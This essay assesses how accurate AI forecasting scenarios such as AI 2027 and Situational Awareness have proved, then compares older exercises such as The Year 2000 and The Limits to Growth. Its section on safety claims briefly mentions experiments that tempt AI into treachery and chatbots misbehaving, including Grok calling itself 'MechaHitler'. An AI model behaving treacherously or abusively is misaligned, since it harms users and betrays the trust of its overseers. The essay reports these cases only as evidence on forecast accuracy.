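The projected takeoff date also depends on whether reality is progressing more slowly than the story or merely started late. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), one reader's review from that autumn, found that the predictions for August had come true by the end of September, and put reality about one month behind. If the delay stays at one month, the takeoff begins in February 2027. If reality instead takes five months to cover every four months of the story, a pace of 80%, the takeoff begins in June. A few months of data are too little to distinguish these two cases.

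In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected the pace to slow because they thought companies would soon be unable to increase computing power and staff as quickly as before. After allowing for this with their computer model, they moved their forecast for the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

By November, Lifland and colleagues thought the opposite was happening. They concluded, mainly from METR's report on Anthropic, that AI was already speeding up AI progress as much as it does about five months later in the scenario. This is compatible with a pace of 75% because the two figures measure different things. The pace multiplier measures how far AI has come since April 2025 on benchmarks, revenue, computing power and other metrics, while the November estimate measures how much AI is contributing to the current speed of progress.

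Real AI can be behind a scenario but catching up to it. Suppose AI in the scenario gains 20 points on some scale by November 2026 and real AI gains only 16, a pace of 80%. Real AI could still be gaining 1.5 points a month by then while the AI in the scenario gains 1.2.

Dividing by a constant pace will give dates that are too late if the acceleration is real and lasts, but it may still be roughly right if much of the acceleration comes from extra computing power, as Tadepalli argues. The November figure also concerns uplift, which had the worst grade in February. Nobody had a good measure of uplift then, and the new one comes mainly from a single company, so part of the apparent jump from far behind to five months ahead is probably due to a change in measurement.

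### Hacking and politics in the story

An independent tracker follows 53 predictions from AI 2027. In April 2026, its maintainer rated 14 as confirmed, three as ahead of schedule, ten as on track, four as behind, 13 as emerging and nine as not yet testable.

Of the 53 predictions, 27 (51%) are confirmed, ahead or on track. Excluding the emerging and untestable predictions raises the share to 27 of 31 (87%). Counting only those confirmed or ahead, because predictions on track have not come true yet, gives 17 of 53 (32%). None of these is the one correct figure, so anyone who quotes a hit rate should also give the denominator.

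The tracker's maintainer noticed that risks were arriving earlier than the capabilities meant to cause them. The main example is Anthropic's Mythos model, which had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws by April 2026. The maintainer compares Mythos with the story's Agent-2 and concludes that it came about a year early. FutureSearch compares it with Agent-1, which becomes a good hacker in the story's late 2025 as a side effect of learning to program. By that comparison, Mythos came a few months late. The maintainer's comparison seems closer because Mythos was arguably much better than "a good hacker", but the story's text does not settle the matter.

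Political predictions are even harder to match to events. In AI 2027, the Department of Defense starts working more closely with the leading AI company in early 2026. FutureSearch recounts that Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. In February 2026 the defence secretary declared the company a "supply chain risk" because it had refused to cross certain lines, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its models. A judge blocked the designation. In the scenario, sympathizers of AI safety lose their jobs or influence in May 2027. FutureSearch sees the same logic in the dispute over Anthropic, with safety treated as disloyalty.

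The resemblance is loose, because the people sidelined in the story are individuals inside a company that gets on well with the government, whereas in reality the government turned on the company itself. Someone who had used AI 2027 to prepare for 2026 would have expected officials to take a strong interest in AI companies, but not this quarrel. FutureSearch also found little sign of China in the public news of the first year, although China has a major part in the scenario.

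### Situational Awareness after two years

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay on the road to superintelligence. It is more an argument than a story, but it contains dated predictions. A scorecard published two years later grades eight of them.

| Prediction | Verdict in mid-2026 |
|---|---|
| AI outperforms college graduates across office work by 2025 or 2026 | On track |
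| Computing power and algorithms each improve about threefold a year | On track |
| Investment grows towards a trillion dollars | On track, ahead of his figures |
| Freely available models fade and America keeps a lasting lead | Wrong |
| AI can do the work of an AI researcher by 2027 | Open |
| The American government starts its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028 | Open |
| An intelligence explosion between 2027 and 2029 | Too early |
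| Superintelligence gives its owner a decisive advantage in the 2030s | Too early |

Aschenbrenner was wrong about free models because Chinese companies kept releasing good ones. The grader puts them three to six months behind the best proprietary models, at a fraction of the price. The very best models are still proprietary, and a more generous grader could point to that. But this grader judged the claim as a careful reader would have understood it in 2024, which is fair because Aschenbrenner's main advice, to guard AI companies' secrets like state secrets, depends on that reading. If a rival can download something nearly as good a few months later, guarding the secrets gains America a few months at most.

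The grader also left out revenue, which seemed well below Aschenbrenner's figure of about $100 billion a year. By July, OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning that much, so the verdict now depends on whether one company has to reach the figure alone.

For each verdict in the scorecard, the grader states in advance what would change it, which every such exercise should do. For example, the verdict on free models would return to "open" if the gap grew to more than 18 months for two generations of models in a row. The grader also discloses that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, helped substantially with the research and drafting.

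### Forecasts without a story

These records mean little without a comparison. The closest one is a survey in which 421 people forecast AI's progress in 2025. Most of them were recruited through AI Digest's newsletter and social media posts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives their median forecasts and the actual results.

| Quantity at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
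|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (AI research; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

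Both the survey respondents and AI 2027 overestimated progress on SWE-bench. AI 2027's revenue forecast was 10% too low, compared with 47% for the survey, but the comparison favors AI 2027. It predicted only the leading company's revenue, and OpenAI's grew less than fourfold during the year. The survey also covered other companies, whose revenue grew from roughly $1 billion to $10 billion. AI 2027 was also written several months later, and the survey gave its respondents an outdated starting figure. Tripling the correct figure would have produced a forecast of about $19 billion, which was still far too low.

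Survey respondents also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its official risk level in several areas. The median estimates were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised the level in all three. The estimates have an average Brier score of 0.52, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2. This is slightly worse than the 0.5 earned by answering 50% every time, though three questions are a very small sample.

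One participant reviewed their own answers on Planned Obsolescence and found they had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue. The usual complaint is the opposite, that AI does better on tests than in business.

The annual State of AI Report (2026) offers a longer record of plain predictions. Each edition makes about ten for the next twelve months, and the next edition grades them. By July 2026, 31 of 59 (53%) had come true. Only two of the ten newest predictions fully came true, which lowered the total to 33 of 69 (48%).

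Kokotajlo's 54% for 2022–2024 is almost the same figure, though he was looking up to three years ahead instead of one. That is impressive if the claims were equally hard to predict, but they probably were not. The State of AI Report tries to predict unusual events, such as a particular takeover falling through, while many of Kokotajlo's claims describe general trends. The report also grades its predictions more strictly than scenarios are usually graded. For example, it predicted that opposition to data centres would sway certain American elections in 2026. Opposition became a campaign issue, and critics of data centres won primaries, but the report gave the prediction only partial credit because the effect on the November results was still unclear.

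The writer Benjamin Todd, who had argued in March 2025 that human-level AI by 2030 was a real possibility, made a wider comparison in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He found that superforecasters, people with the best records in forecasting tournaments, had been among the most pessimistic about AI progress. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. In a survey from December 2024, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics around 2054, but AI solved one in September 2026.

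Even AI 2027, which Todd ranks among the most accurate forecasts, underestimated revenue. In the scenario, the leading company has revenue of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

This does not show that writing a story makes a forecast better. The AI 2027 team expected fast progress before writing the scenario, and forecasts that assumed fast progress have all done well since. Testing whether the story helped would require comparing storytellers with other forecasters who predicted equally early dates. The leaders of AI companies are the closest match. Todd found that they were only slightly too optimistic, and that what they promised within six months usually took six to eighteen. They did about as well as AI 2027 without writing a story, though they had inside knowledge of their own products.

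### Which kinds of claim did well

Scenario writers were most accurate about what AI would be able to do. They correctly predicted that chatbots would be followed by models that reason at length and then by agents, and their dates were usually right to within a year or two. Their predictions of specific benchmark scores were less reliable. The State of AI Report's predictions show a similar pattern. With half credit for partial hits, they scored 75% on the AI industry, 63% on research, and 38% on both geopolitics and investment, which had four predictions each.

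Nearly everyone underestimated revenue. AI 2027's valuations were too high in 2025 but about right by spring 2026, as Lifland wrote in a comment on Second Thoughts. Investors can change their minds about a company within weeks, so one bad valuation forecast is weak evidence that a forecaster is unreliable.

The writers predicted the subjects of political conflict better than the specific events or their timing. Kokotajlo predicted American chip controls but got the date wrong by more than a year. AI 2027 expected the Pentagon to become involved, but did not expect it to blacklist a leading company. State of AI predicted in 2018 that chips would become part of the trade war between America and China within a year. It marked this as a miss in 2019, but chips were at the centre of export controls by 2022.

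Safety claims are the hardest to grade. Kokotajlo predicted in 2021 that researchers would set up situations in which an AI could gain by treachery and then argue about what the results meant. He and Collier agree that this happened often in 2025. In AI 2027, models in late 2025 no longer misbehave as badly as Microsoft's Bing chatbot did in 2023, unless users push them to. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* lists a possible counterexample, in which Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler", but leaves the verdict open because users had partly provoked it. A reader also pointed out that nobody can confirm a prediction that a model shares its makers' goals; it can only be disproved.

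### Few cases and friendly graders

The people who made the predictions also did much of the grading. Lifland co-wrote AI 2027 and graded it. He also commented on the review of Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, after which the reviewer changed several scores, and his group helped to analyse the survey. This does not prove that the grading was lenient, since Lifland and Kokotajlo chose a headline figure of 65% when averaging all the predictions directly would have given 75% or 84%. They also published the spreadsheet and conceded several failures. The larger problem is that they may read a vague sentence more generously than a stranger would, because they know what they meant.

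Well-known successes are also a biased sample. If twenty people had each written a scenario in 2021 with a 10% chance of looking prophetic, there would be an 88% chance that at least one of them did:

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

If many people had written detailed AI stories in 2021, readers would now remember the most accurate one and forget the others. Few people did, so the bias is probably smaller than that. It hardly affects *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness*, which were famous before anyone could check them. They are therefore better evidence about scenarios than the 2021 story, even though its score looks more impressive.

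The number of cases is still very small. Kokotajlo was the main author of two of the three works, and all three assume that AI will advance quickly, so their success is closer to one correct prediction than to three. If progress had stalled in 2024, all three would look bad.

Collier asked Kokotajlo how much his first scenario's success should raise her confidence in AI 2027. "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either," he replied. AI 2027 covers fewer years than the first scenario but more technological change, including AI that keeps learning after its release, new designs for AI systems and the intelligence explosion. The grades so far cover only predictions about what comes before these events. A reader on Second Thoughts described AI 2027 as two stories, one in which things continue more or less normally until early 2027 and another in which AI suddenly takes over most office work.

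## The accuracy of older scenario exercises

Scenarios from before the AI boom cover longer periods, and some describe years that have already arrived. One of the most famous is *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. Kahn worked on nuclear strategy at RAND before co-founding the Hudson Institute, and some writers on scenario analysis call him a father of the field.

### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

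The book lists 100 technical innovations as very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had a panel of eight experts judge them. As Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, explains, each expert independently rated each forecast on a five-point scale:

1. Bingo: a truly remarkable prediction that came true
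2. Okay: a good prediction that came true
3. Not yet: something that might still happen
4. Oops: just wrong
5. What?: as in "What were they thinking?"

A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45% passed. This rule was strict enough that a forecast would fail if seven experts chose "okay" and one chose "not yet", for an average of 2.125. Most of the panel may therefore have thought that some of the failed forecasts had come true.

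The best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication and the widespread use of computers in business. The worst-rated included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. Albright sorted the forecasts into nine fields. About 80% of those on computers and communication were correct, compared with 50% or less in every other field. Kahn and Wiener would have seemed much more accurate if they had written only about computers, but they could hardly have known in 1967 to choose that field.

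Albright asks whether Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, made computing more predictable. An explanation less flattering to forecasters is that when a field moves faster than expected, most items on any optimistic list will arrive before the deadline, whether or not the forecaster understands why. The economist Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, writes that someone who extended the trends of 1966 would have expected too much change in materials, transport, medicines and lifestyles, and too little only in electronics.

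The list also cannot show that its writers were too cautious about dates, because an innovation that arrived in 1975 counts the same as one that arrived in 1999. The only possible error is to expect something too soon, and more than half of the forecasts were either too early or describe things that may never happen. Some failed for reasons that had little to do with technology. Kay notes that automated grocery stores were feasible by 1998 but that people did not want them.

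Kahn and Wiener wrote that their book was not an attempt to "predict" any particular aspect of the future. But they also wrote that a responsible person could argue that each of their 100 innovations was very likely, and that they would probably agree in 90–95% of cases. Muehlhauser infers their confidence from a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, which they called even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. The top of that range is odds of five to one in favour, or a probability of 83%. If the first list was more likely than the second, each of its items had a chance above 83%, and Kahn and Wiener should have expected at least 83 successes. There were 45.

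On a softer reading, they agreed only that 90–95 of the innovations had a "great likelihood", which might mean as little as 65%. They should still have expected at least 0.65 × 90, or about 59, to occur. They were overconfident on either reading, though they may have made one large mistake about the general pace of technology rather than dozens of separate ones.

### The curves of *The Limits to Growth*

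*The Limits to Growth* (1972) covers far more of the world in far less detail. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote it for the Club of Rome, using a computer model called World3. The model simulates the whole planet from 1900 to 2100 but has no countries, wars or elections. It produces eight curves, for population, births, deaths, food, industrial output, services, resources and pollution.

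The team ran World3 with different assumptions. In the "standard run", which kept them in line with 1900–1970, growth continues into the early 21st century and then collapses. The "comprehensive technology" scenario assumed much more recycling, higher farm yields and far less pollution. The "stabilized world" scenario added social changes, such as smaller families.

*A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality* (Turner, 2008) checked these three scenarios against data for 1970–2000. It allowed a gap of up to 20% between a scenario's curve and the data in 2000, and up to 50% between their rates of change. The standard run fitted the data best.

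| Quantity | Measured by | Standard run in 2000 | Comprehensive technology in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food per person | Calories supplied | About 5% off | Much too high |
| Industrial output per person | UN production index | Within 15% | Much too high |
| Services per person | Electricity use and literacy | Close to electricity, too high for literacy | 35% too high for electricity, 80% for literacy |
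| Pollution | Carbon dioxide above its 1900 level | About 15% off | Less than half the real level |

*Is Global Collapse Imminent?* (Turner, 2014) found that the standard run still matched the data after about forty years. This is a good record for a simple model, but it mainly confirms that the world kept growing. It is weak evidence about the collapse, because the two mechanisms that cause the collapse had hardly begun to operate. In World3, extracting resources becomes much more expensive once less than half of them are left, and Turner estimated that 76–91% were left in 2000. Pollution has to reach about 40 times its 1970 level before it cuts life expectancy by 10%, and in 2000 it was at two or three times the 1970 level.

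The technology scenario assumes that people recycle 75% of materials and cut the pollution from production to a quarter of its 1970 value. People did not do this, so the scenario's poor fit does not show that World3 was wrong about technology. A scenario that depends on a policy can fairly be graded only if someone adopts the policy. The same will apply to AI 2040 if America and China never agree to slow down.

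In *Update to Limits to Growth*, Herrington (2021) repeated the exercise with a 2004 revision of World3. She used ten variables and added a scenario with twice the natural resources. The table shows how often each scenario was the closest fit, including ties.

| Scenario | How it ends | Closest fits |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual (the standard run) | Collapse as resources run out | 4 |
| Business as usual with double the resources | Collapse caused by pollution | 6 |
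| Comprehensive technology | Decline without collapse | 7 |
| Stabilized world | Stable population and high welfare | 3 |

The two scenarios that fit best end very differently, but Herrington explains that they barely diverge before 2020. Small differences decide the ranking. On human welfare, the technology scenario fit best because its rate of change was off by 40%, within the 50% limit, while two others were off by 62% and 67%. Herrington warns that another year of data could change such a result.

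Turner and Herrington both show that the book did not predict collapse by the end of the 20th century, though critics often claim it did. In the standard run the sharp decline starts around 2030, so the most important dates are still untested. Nebel (2023), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, adjusted World3 to fit newer data and found the same pattern of growth and collapse, with most of the peaks higher and a few years later. If that is right, the original dates were slightly too early.

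*The Limits to Growth* called its graphs predictive "only in the most limited sense of the word". They were meant to show how the world system tends to behave, not its state in a particular year. Turner largely follows that intent and grades the graphs by magnitudes and trends.

### Intelligence reports without a score

The US National Intelligence Council, which produces long-range analysis for the government, has published its Global Trends reports since 1997. They look 15 to 20 years ahead and cover a wide range of subjects, from demography to war. Nobody seems to have published the share of their forecasts that proved correct.

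The National Intelligence Council commissioned an academic review of its first four reports. According to its *Track Record of Global Trends Works*, the reviewers wanted more attention to America's role, because the earlier reports had assumed that the United States would remain central. The reports covered the whole world but held this assumption fixed without saying so, which shows that a wide scope does not prevent unstated assumptions.

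In *Assessing Futures Intelligence*, Wirtz and George (2022) also look for analytical biases in the report on 2025. They observe that intelligence scholars and practitioners have spent relatively little time working out why such estimates succeed or fail.

NightWatch, an intelligence commentary in Townhall (2012), is much harsher. It says it is hard to imagine a trends assessment more wrong than the first report, which looked ahead to 2010. It also criticizes the report for repeatedly predicting that nations' "agendas" will change without defining the word. These two criticisms do not fit together well, because nobody can show that a forecast of changed agendas was wrong without knowing what a changed agenda is.

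Some of the predictions were specific. The Monkey Cage's *Improving Intelligence Forecasting* (2012) quotes the political scientist Michael Horowitz and Philip Tetlock on two of them. A 1997 prediction that Saddam Hussein would no longer rule Iraq by 2010 came true in 2003, when the United States invaded. A later prediction, that the world would be multipolar by 2025, was more generic, and whether it is correct depends on what "multipolar" means. Horowitz and Tetlock doubt that anyone can do much better than chance over 15 to 20 years, but they would still like the Council to give explicit, testable probabilities.

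The National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2030* (2012) calls prediction an impossible feat and instead offers a framework for thinking about possible futures. But the Washington Times (2012) presented the report's contents as forecasts, including that the world's middle class would triple by 2030 and that the United States would no longer be the sole superpower.

### The case against judging scenarios by accuracy

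Scenario planners would object to much of this grading. Their tradition runs from Kahn through Pierre Wack, who made the method famous at the oil company Shell in the early 1970s. Its purpose is to improve decisions by making managers question their assumptions.

In *A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight*, Ramirez, Lang and colleagues describe a current version of the method, developed at Oxford. It starts from the "ghost scenario", the future that a company's leaders assume without saying so. The planners list these assumptions, choose a few that matter most, and write stories in which those assumptions turn out to be wrong. A good scenario in this method is "plausible, not probable".

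Fazer, a Finnish food company, identified 15 assumptions that its managers shared, many of them about the supply of raw materials. In one of the resulting scenarios, climate change badly damages the crops Fazer needs and the countermeasures fail. Until then the company had seen climate change mainly as a matter of cutting its own emissions. Unum, a British insurer that sells employee benefits, tested assumptions about AI's effect on jobs and about government intervention in the labour market. It compared its ghost scenario with three alternatives set in 2040.

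In this tradition, Ramirez and colleagues argue for a narrow scope because managers lose interest when a scenario has no bearing on the decisions they face. They choose a few subjects for their relevance to the user, without considering whether a narrower scenario is more likely to come true.

There are good reasons not to judge scenarios by accuracy alone. A warning may turn out false because people acted on it and prevented the outcome, and an accurate warning can be useless if nobody listens. *Foresight Myths, Debunked* (2025), from the Berlin think tank GPPi, gives the example of Germany's eastern neighbours, whose warnings about Russia went unheeded before the invasion of Ukraine. A scenario that persuaded German officials to prepare would have been valuable even if it got the year and the route of the attack wrong.

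Ramirez and colleagues go further and argue that under deep uncertainty, judgments about what is probable are impossible. This is harder to accept, because decisions require such judgments. Convergence Analysis, which favours scenario planning for AI policy, concedes that a strategy will usually work in some scenarios and fail in others. Choosing a strategy therefore requires judging which scenarios are more likely.

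Suppose a chocolate maker can pay €2 million for a second source of cocoa, which would save it €10 million if its main source fails. The contract is worth buying if the chance of failure is above 20%:

€2 million ÷ €10 million = 0.2

A story in which the harvest fails may usefully have led someone to think of the contract, but the company can't learn from it whether the chance of failure is 5% or 50%. The company only needs a reason to think that the chance is above or below 20%, not a precise forecast. Convergence Analysis sees scenarios and forecasting as complementary in much this way, with scenarios helping to find the questions that forecasters should answer.

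When a scenario comes with expensive advice, such as the data centres that *Europe 2031* recommends, its probability matters more.

The evidence that scenario planning improves decisions is weak. Fazer and Unum both report that the exercise helped them question their strategies, but two of the article's four authors work at those companies, and the article doesn't compare them with similar companies that planned differently. AI tools cut the time needed to produce the scenario texts and videos by an estimated 50% at Fazer and 40% at Unum, but that isn't evidence that the strategies are better. The randomized trial by Mellers and colleagues is stronger evidence, though it measured forecasts, not decisions, and found only a small benefit from scenario training.

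A widely read scenario may still have little effect on policy. *The Limits to Growth* sold millions of copies in 30 languages, but Turner notes that three decades later its writers acknowledged that governments had not made the fundamental changes it recommended.

### Why long-range records teach so little

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Muehlhauser looked at past forecasting exercises to learn how far his employer, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, could rely on forecasts of ten years or more. He searched for systematic evaluations of these exercises and paid for a new one, Mullins's *Retrospective Analysis of Long-term Forecasts*. He concluded that it is difficult to learn much of value from the exercises.

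Many old forecasts are too vague to grade. In 1964, forecasters expected a central data storage facility with "wide access" to be in use between 1971 and 1991. Muehlhauser points out that the internet made this true in different decades, depending on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of people. Another 1964 forecast was that automation would advance to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. That phrase could include chess computers or exclude every machine that existed in 2000. By contrast, a 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000 is easy to check, and the actual figure was about 6.1 billion.

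Precise forecasts can also be hard to check. One from 1980 predicted that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000. The two sources that Mullins's team found had no figures for exactly that year, and the count depends on how city boundaries are drawn.

Most forecasters did not say how confident they were, which makes their accuracy hard to judge. Being right half the time is a good result if each forecast was given a 50% chance, but a poor one if each was given 90%. Kahn and Wiener, unusually, left enough clues for Muehlhauser to estimate their confidence, though he had to choose between two readings of one sentence.

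Most of these exercises also lack a baseline. Nobody in 1967 asked ordinary engineers about the same 100 innovations, so it is unclear whether 45% was better than they would have managed. For the same reason, the 54% that Kokotajlo's first scenario scored for 2022–2024 does not show that forecasting has improved since 1967.

Muehlhauser also doubts that accuracy mattered much to many of the forecasters. The most prominent exercises he found had no plan to check the results, which gave forecasters less reason to be cautious. As far as he could tell, neither the original teams nor their funders ever checked them. Forecasters also rarely competed on the same questions.

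None of this shows that long-range forecasting is impossible. A reader in the LessWrong discussion *How feasible is long range forecasting* objected to treating feasibility as a yes-or-no question, because some subjects are far more predictable than others. Albright's results support that view, since a single hit rate for *The Year 2000* hides the difference in accuracy between its forecasts about computers and its forecasts about hibernation.

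### Short stories about fast change

AI stories that cover two to five years avoid some of these problems. Tetlock's early study of experts, which Muehlhauser considers among the best evidence available, compared forecasts for one or two years with forecasts that mostly covered three to five. Accuracy fell towards chance over the longer period, but less than Muehlhauser had expected from how people usually cite the result. The hit rate of a 33-year exercise is therefore a poor estimate of how accurate a three-year story will be.

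The number of years a scenario covers may be the wrong measure of how hard it is to predict, though. If AI research accelerates as it does in AI 2027, the last year of that scenario may contain as much change as the decades Kahn and Wiener tried to forecast, and could be just as hard to foresee. If research does not accelerate that way, the later chapters will be wrong because they assume it does.

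The high score Albright gave the computing forecasts is mildly encouraging for predictions about AI capabilities. It lends less support to the robot factories, medical advances and new weapons that appear later in such stories, because Kahn and Wiener expected too much in those fields. One exercise is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the grades for recent AI scenarios, which were better on technology than on politics.

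The two endings of AI 2027 are a closer parallel to Herrington's comparison. They share the same events until they split, so data from before the split cannot be evidence for one ending over the other, however well the data fit the shared events.

Short-range scenarios have the advantage that their writers are still around to answer for them. Lifland and Kokotajlo published grades of their own predictions within a year. They also state medians and ranges for their main milestones, so later graders will not have to guess how confident they were, as Muehlhauser had to with Kahn and Wiener.

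A scenario that covers a short period also leaves less room for error in its dates. A three-year error is about a tenth of the period that *The Year 2000* covers, and it hardly matters in a model that runs to 2100. *AI 2027* has only 33 months between its publication and the end of its takeoff. If its events happened as described but three years late, a government that had used it to decide when to have safeguards ready could have planned for the wrong administration.
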